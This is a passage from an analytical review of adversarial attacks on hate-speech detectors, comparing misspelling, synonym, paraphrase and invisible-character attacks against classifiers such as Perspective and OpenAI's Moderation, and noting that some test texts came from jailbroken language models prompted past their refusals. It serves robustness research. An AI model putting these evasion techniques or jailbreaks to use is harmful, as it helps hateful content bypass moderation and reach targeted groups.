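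GermEval provides more evidence of evasion, because only about 42 labels were still correct after the attack. If the classifier had originally caught 200 toxic comments, it must have missed at least 158 of them once they were misspelled, an evasion rate of 79% or more.

A separate success rate for offensive posts would show which of the two defences is better at preventing evasion.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

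Khan and colleagues suggest that the corrector had trouble on HASOC because the test posts contain many unknown words, but they don't test this explanation. They don't discuss why the abstaining classifier did worse on GermEval. The explanations below are all hypotheses.

The corrector replaces unknown words with known ones, so it should do more damage when a test set contains many words that the training posts lack. This fits its weaker result on HASOC, where its corrections moved the text further from the original. But it could explain only the corrector's share of the change in the gap between the defences, which is 4.2 of 14.3 points. GermEval's test set should also contain many unknown words, since its comments come from the first year of the pandemic and the training comments from the year before. Counting the unknown words in both test sets would be an easy way to check whether HASOC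 has more.

Offensive posts made up only 6% to 7% of the abstaining HASOC classifier's training mixture, assuming the attack succeeded as often on the training posts as on the test posts. Toxic comments made up 18% to 21% of the GermEval training mixture.

A classifier will probably seldom use the label "offensive" if that label was rare in its training data. When it fails to detect the typos in a harmless post, it will therefore probably still label the post harmless, and the attack fails. This would happen often on HASOC, where most of the attacked posts are harmless, and could explain much of the 1% success rate. However, the corrector should also benefit from the many harmless posts, and it did worse on HASOC than on GermEval.

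A classifier that can't interpret a post might default to the most common label, which is "harmless" on HASOC and "non-toxic" on GermEval. The undefended classifiers did not do this with most of the attacked posts. If they had, only offensive or toxic posts could have changed labels, and the success rates could not have exceeded 19% on HASOC and 54% on GermEval. This may not hold for random typos, because the attack searches for the typos that do the most harm.

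Suppose the corrector replaces so many words that the HASOC classifier labels every corrected post as harmless. The attack then fails on every harmless post and succeeds on every offensive post that the classifier previously detected. If there were 68 of these, the success rate would be 68 out of 714, or 9.5%, which matches the published figure. The match may well be a coincidence, but the HASOC result looks like good protection and is still compatible with a defence that lets every offensive post through.

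On GermEval, the classifier labelled 651 comments correctly. Only 594 comments in the test set are non-toxic, so at least 57 of those 651 were toxic. If the classifier had labelled every comment non-toxic after the attack and correction, the attack's success rate would have been at least 8.8%, but the published rate is 5.3%. On the same assumptions as before, some toxic comments must therefore have kept their correct label. This makes the GermEval result better evidence that correcting the spelling protects a classifier.

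An attack stops as soon as the label flips, and it should need fewer typos when the classifier's confidence is lower. The GermEval classifier was less accurate than the HASOC one, so its confidence was probably lower too. In the printed examples, the attack misspelled ten and six words in the HASOC posts but only two and four in the GermEval posts.

An altered post with fewer typos looks more like an ordinary post, so it would be harder for the abstaining classifier to recognise. It would also be easier for the corrector to repair, because it has fewer words to restore. Fewer typos alone would therefore explain both halves of the reversal, though the only evidence is four posts that Khan and colleagues selected as illustrations. Unknown words and class balance could together produce the same pattern. Comparing the defences on posts with equal numbers of typos would help to separate these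 explanations, since the reversal should shrink if the number of typos is the main cause.

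## Repeating robustness tests on other datasets and models

Khan and colleagues ran each German test once, and the defence that did better on one dataset did worse on the other. Repeating a test helps show how much its result depends on the particular texts, thresholds and software. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attacked three English hate-speech detectors. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attacks on the same texts and then on others. The most effective attack stayed the same, but individual success rates changed by up to 13 percentage points.

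### The original attacks

Shen and colleagues collected 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups from six language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three of the researchers labelled the texts by hand, 3,641 of them as hateful. For the attacks, the team drew 120 hateful texts flagged by each of three detectors: Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation service, and TweetHate, a downloadable model built on RoBERTa.

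DeepWordBug misspells words, PWWS and TextFooler replace them with synonyms, and TextBugger does both. A fifth attack uses a language model to paraphrase the whole text. All five are black-box attacks that use the detector's scores.

Every text in this test is hateful, so every successful attack is an evasion. The success rates are therefore more useful to a moderator than the German ones, which combine evasions with false alarms.

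The attack success rates leave out hateful texts that a detector misses without any attack. TweetHate caught 80.8% of the hateful texts in the full collection when they were not attacked, and DeepWordBug got 75.8% of the attacked texts past it. If that rate held for every hateful text TweetHate normally catches, the detector would catch about 20% of all hateful texts under attack (0.808 × (1 − 0.758)).

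### The same texts, a new sample and newly generated texts

Becker and colleagues first attacked the same 120 texts, using the original attack code. They then attacked 120 other texts from the same collection, and finally 120 texts from a new collection they had generated with nine language models. A text counted as hateful if it scored at least 0.356 on Perspective or 0.5 on TweetHate. The table gives the attack success rates for these two detectors. OpenAI's detector had changed between the studies, so it needs a separate comparison.

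| Detector and attack | Published in 2025 | Same texts | New sample | New collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, DeepWordBug | 78.2% | 77.3% | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Perspective, TextBugger | 84.9% | 86.6% | 76.7% | 89.2% |
| Perspective, PWWS | 93.3% | 93.3% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Perspective, TextFooler | 96.6% | 96.6% | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| Perspective, TextFooler without identity words | 85.2% | 85.7% | 76.7% | 80.8% |
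| Perspective, paraphrase | 82.4% | 84.9% | 79.8% | 84.2% |
| TweetHate, DeepWordBug | 75.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| TweetHate, TextBugger | 78.3% | 77.5% | 69.4% | 65.5% |
| TweetHate, PWWS | 88.3% | 88.3% | 84.7% | 88.2% |
| TweetHate, TextFooler | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 97.5% |
| TweetHate, TextFooler without identity words | 95.2% | 91.7% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| TweetHate, paraphrase | 83.3% | 88.3% | 79.8% | 83.3% |

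("Without identity words" means that the attack may not change words that name a group.)

On the same texts, eight of the twelve rates changed by less than one point. The largest change was 5 points, for paraphrases against TweetHate. This is good evidence that the published figures are repeatable, but the rerun would also have repeated any mistake in the attack code.

On the new sample, ten of the twelve rates fell, and the average was 6.2 points lower than in the rerun on the original texts. Becker and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0012 for this drop, which makes it look more certain than it is. The test treats the twelve rates as independent, but they all come from the same two sets of texts, so one unusually easy set would raise most of them together. For a success rate of 85%, the difference between two samples of 120 has a margin of error of about 9 points.

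TextFooler had the highest success rate in every column for both detectors. DeepWordBug usually had the lowest, but its rate against TweetHate ranged from 66.7% to 76.7%. A developer could rely more on TextFooler ranking first than on any exact percentage.

### How the texts were chosen

Becker and colleagues found that Shen and colleagues had used two different thresholds for OpenAI's Moderation. A text needed a score of at least 0.055 to enter the sample, but during the attack the detector flagged only texts above 0.37. Six of the 120 texts therefore scored below 0.37 before the attack.

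Shen and colleagues appear to have left these six texts out of their success rates. The published rate for DeepWordBug against Moderation is 72.8%, which fits 83 successes out of 114 but no whole number of successes out of 120. Most of the other rates for this detector also fit a total of 114.

The mismatch could still have affected the other two detectors, since texts that are borderline for one detector may also easily get past another. Becker and colleagues suggest that these few texts could explain the drop on the new sample. They cannot quite explain all of it, because replacing six of 120 texts changes a success rate by at most 5 points.

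The original sample also underrepresented texts from "jailbroken" models, which were given prompts written to get around their refusal to produce hate speech. These texts made up 83% of the sample but 95% of the texts eligible for it. The other texts may have been milder and easier to disguise. Chance could explain the rest of the drop, or all of it.

### Texts from newer language models

Three of the nine language models used for the new collection, GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hateful texts. Five models from the original study produced 75% of the 5,054 hateful texts, and Mistral-Instruct, a small open model, produced the rest. The new collection therefore tests a smaller change than you would expect from nine models, and the last column mostly describes new output from older models.

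A language model, GPT-5-mini, also replaced the human labellers. Becker and colleagues checked 900 of its labels by hand and agreed with 87.6%. People agreed with about 79% of its "hateful" labels. Some of the attacked texts may therefore have been harmless, and an attack that changed a detector's label for one of them from "hateful" to "harmless" would have corrected an error. Requiring all three detectors to flag each text probably removed many such cases.

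Both collections contain only generated texts, and both studies found that detectors performed worse on a separate set of human-written posts. In the original study, TweetHate's F1 was 0.864 on the generated texts and 0.742 on the human ones. This is a little surprising, since Gröndahl and colleagues found that detectors work well only on the type of data they were trained on, and TweetHate was trained on tweets. Differences in labelling may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, the success rates for generated texts may not hold for ordinary posts.

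### A newer version of OpenAI's detector

OpenAI had deprecated the Moderation model that Shen and colleagues attacked, so Becker and colleagues used its successor, omni-Moderation. On the original texts, five of the six attack success rates were lower than before. The rate fell from 72.8% to 71.1% for DeepWordBug and from 95.5% to 82.5% for TextFooler without identity words, but rose from 97.4% to 99.1% for unrestricted TextFooler.

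Becker and colleagues conclude that the new model is slightly more robust. This may be right, but they kept the threshold of 0.37, and the two models may score texts differently on the scale from 0 to 1. For example, if an altered text scores 0.30 on the old model and 0.40 on the new one, the attack succeeds only against the old model. But if the new model scores every text 0.10 higher, it will also flag more harmless posts. A fair comparison would use thresholds that give both models the same false-alarm rate on unaltered texts.

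Thresholds also affected Becker and colleagues' tests without attacks. They chose new thresholds to maximise F1, which can give the best results on average but poor results for one group. Most detectors then wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people. Becker and colleagues attribute this to their thresholds because the problem did not appear in the original results.

### Checking that the altered texts are still hateful

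An attack that makes the text harmless has not usefully evaded the detector. Shen and colleagues therefore took 30 texts and read the altered versions from each attack on each detector to check whether they were still hateful and still targeted the same group.

The next table shows the original success rates multiplied by the share of altered texts that passed this check. The published shares match whole-number counts only if they are shares of the successful attacks. For example, 76.0% can be 19 out of 25, but no whole number out of 30 gives 76.0%.

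| Attack | Perspective | Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78% → 59% | 73% → 64% | 76% → 61% |
| TextFooler | 97% → 71% | 97% → 90% | 98% → 84% |
| TextFooler without identity words | 85% → 81% | 96% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase | 82% → 29% | 94% → 42% | 83% → 33% |

Fewer than half of the paraphrases that fooled the detector were still as hateful as the originals, so most of paraphrasing's apparent successes were not real evasions. TextFooler flips fewer labels but produces more real evasions when it cannot change identity words. Without that restriction, it often replaces the name of the group, which fools the detector but also changes whom the text attacks.

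These corrected rates are rough. If 22 of 30 texts pass the check, the margin of error is about 16 points. Becker and colleagues found that 70% to 100% of the altered texts stayed equally hateful, except for paraphrases, but they read only ten texts per combination, which is too few to confirm any single figure.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two synonym attacks, including TextFooler. They found that the replacements often changed the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they raised the required similarity to a level at which people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and tightened the grammar check, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

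In HateBench, protecting identity words lowered TextFooler's success by only 2 to 11 points. That rule protects the target of the insult but allows loose synonyms everywhere else, so it is much less strict than the rules of Morris and colleagues. The effect of strict rules also depends on the task. TFAdjusted, the stricter version of TextFooler, still succeeded on 58% of posts about rumours against an undefended BERT when Chai and colleagues tested their December 2025 detector.

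### Misspellings and synonyms in English

HateBench contradicts the German study on which attacks do more damage. In German, misspellings flipped far more labels than word replacements did. In English, TextFooler, which replaces words, beat DeepWordBug, which misspells them, on all three detectors in every repetition, and its lead held after the human check.

The number of altered words does not explain this. In the original test, TextFooler changed 11% to 12% of the words and DeepWordBug 13% to 14%. Misspellings therefore did less damage per word than synonyms here, whereas the English film-review experiments suggested the opposite.

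Which attack a test uses probably matters more than whether the attack changes characters or words. DeepWordBug is a fairly simple character-level attack. Charmer, which also changes characters but searches much more thoroughly, beat the word-level attack TextFooler on all five tasks in tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues. A developer testing whether a detector can withstand misspellings should use a strong search, because a low success rate for DeepWordBug may only mean that it missed the harmful typos.

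### White-box attacks on a copy of the detector

Even if a company keeps its detector's internals secret, an attacker may be able to train a similar model on the detector's outputs and study that copy. Shen and colleagues tested this with copies built on BERT and RoBERTa. They altered texts until the copy classified them as harmless, then gave each text to the real detector once.

They ran TextFooler on the copies with and without gradients. The table averages the success rates against the real detectors over six combinations (two types of copy and three detectors). The last three rows come from Becker and colleagues, who used omni-Moderation instead of the older OpenAI model.

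| Texts | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | 35.6% | 37.1% |
| Same texts | 35.3% | 38.6% |
| New sample | 34.2% | 34.6% |
| New collection | 33.7% | 34.2% |

Both versions did much worse than running TextFooler directly on the real detectors, which succeeded about 97% of the time. Many changes that fool the copy don't work on the real detectors.

Shen and colleagues found that gradients made the attack slightly more successful, and Becker and colleagues say that their own results agree. Their figures support this on the original texts but hardly at all on the new sample and the new collection, where gradients raised the success rate in four of twelve combinations, lowered it in five and made no difference in three. Gradients still saved some computation by reducing the number of times the attack had to query the copy.

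This suggests that white-box access to a similar model is a poor substitute for white-box access to the real detector, though it doesn't settle how useful access to the real detector would be.

### Posts the classifier already had wrong

Aggarwal and Vishwakarma (2024), in *Exposing the Achilles’ heel of textual hate speech classifiers*, used look-alike letters and invisible characters against several models they had fine-tuned on two datasets. Their attack needs no access to the models' internals. It also avoids much of the problem with synonyms, since an invisible character doesn't change how the text looks to a reader.

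According to Chai and colleagues, this attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1%. The sample must have included posts that the classifier already got wrong, about 8.2% of the total, because accuracy would have started at 100% if every post had been correctly classified.

Leaving those posts out makes little difference here, since it raises the accuracy after the attack only to 14.3%. It would matter more for a classifier that made more mistakes before the attack.

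### Random noise

Many robustness tests do not search for changes that harm the classifier's performance. For example, *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (Abusaqer and Saquer, 2026) added random errors to 3,000 tweets and compared an ordinary RoBERTa classifier with the paper's own extension of it. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Change to the characters | RoBERTa | RoBERTa-OTA |
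|---|---|---|
| None | 97.49% | 98.53% |
| 5% deleted | 92.56% | 94.19% |
| 10% deleted | 85.45% | 88.67% |
| 15% deleted | 76.17% | 79.64% |
| 15% replaced | 79.02% | 81.77% |
| 15% inserted | 81.20% | 85.82% |

With 15% of characters deleted, the new model leads by 3.5 points, but it already led by 1.0 point on clean text, so its robustness advantage is about 2.4 points.

Abusaqer and Saquer attribute the improvement to a graph that describes five categories of hate speech, such as hate based on religion or gender. They argue that this knowledge helps the model when words are misspelled. This is doubtful because, by their description, the graph and its starting values are the same for every tweet. The trained model therefore adds the same numbers to each tweet, which cannot help identify a misspelled word. The new model also has an extra attention layer and a deeper classification layer,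 which are more plausible reasons for the improvement.

The test also does not measure evasion, because every tweet belongs to one of the five hate categories and the classifier has no "harmless" label. Every error is one kind of hate mistaken for another.

The noise test may also have included training tweets, and the researchers don't say that they kept them separate. Before noise was added, RoBERTa labelled 97.50% of the 3,000 tweets correctly, but it averaged only 95.02% in cross-validation, where each model is tested on tweets it wasn't trained on. That gap is too large to be chance in a random sample of this size. A model may be more likely to label a damaged tweet correctly if it was trained on the original.

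In another test, Abusaqer and Saquer replaced words with slang at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and each model had the same accuracy at all three. RoBERTa's accuracy differed from its clean accuracy by the equivalent of one tweet. The replacement list probably matched very few words, so the stable scores are weak evidence that the models understand slang.

### Why random errors are easier than chosen ones

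Even a well-run noise test cannot measure resistance to an attacker. Random noise gives the classifier one altered version of a post, while an attacker can try many versions and keep the worst. Suppose that each misspelling has a probability $q$ of flipping the label, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of $K$ misspellings works is

$$1 - (1-q)^K$$

If $q$ is 2%, a random misspelling leaves the label unchanged 98% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who can try 100 misspellings would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The true figure could be much lower, because some posts are hard to flip with any typo. But the example shows how a classifier that does very well on random misspellings can still do badly against an attacker who searches for one that works.

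An attacker can also put the errors in the words that matter most, and may not need gradients or even the detector's scores to find them. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, asked people which words in a post they would disguise, then tested detectors on four datasets with 12 ways of disguising words. Disguising the words people chose did almost as much damage as disguising those chosen by a white-box attack, and much more than disguising words from a fixed list used for every post. People who write hateful posts can presumably make the same guesses, so a noise test that picks characters at random will underestimate what they can do.
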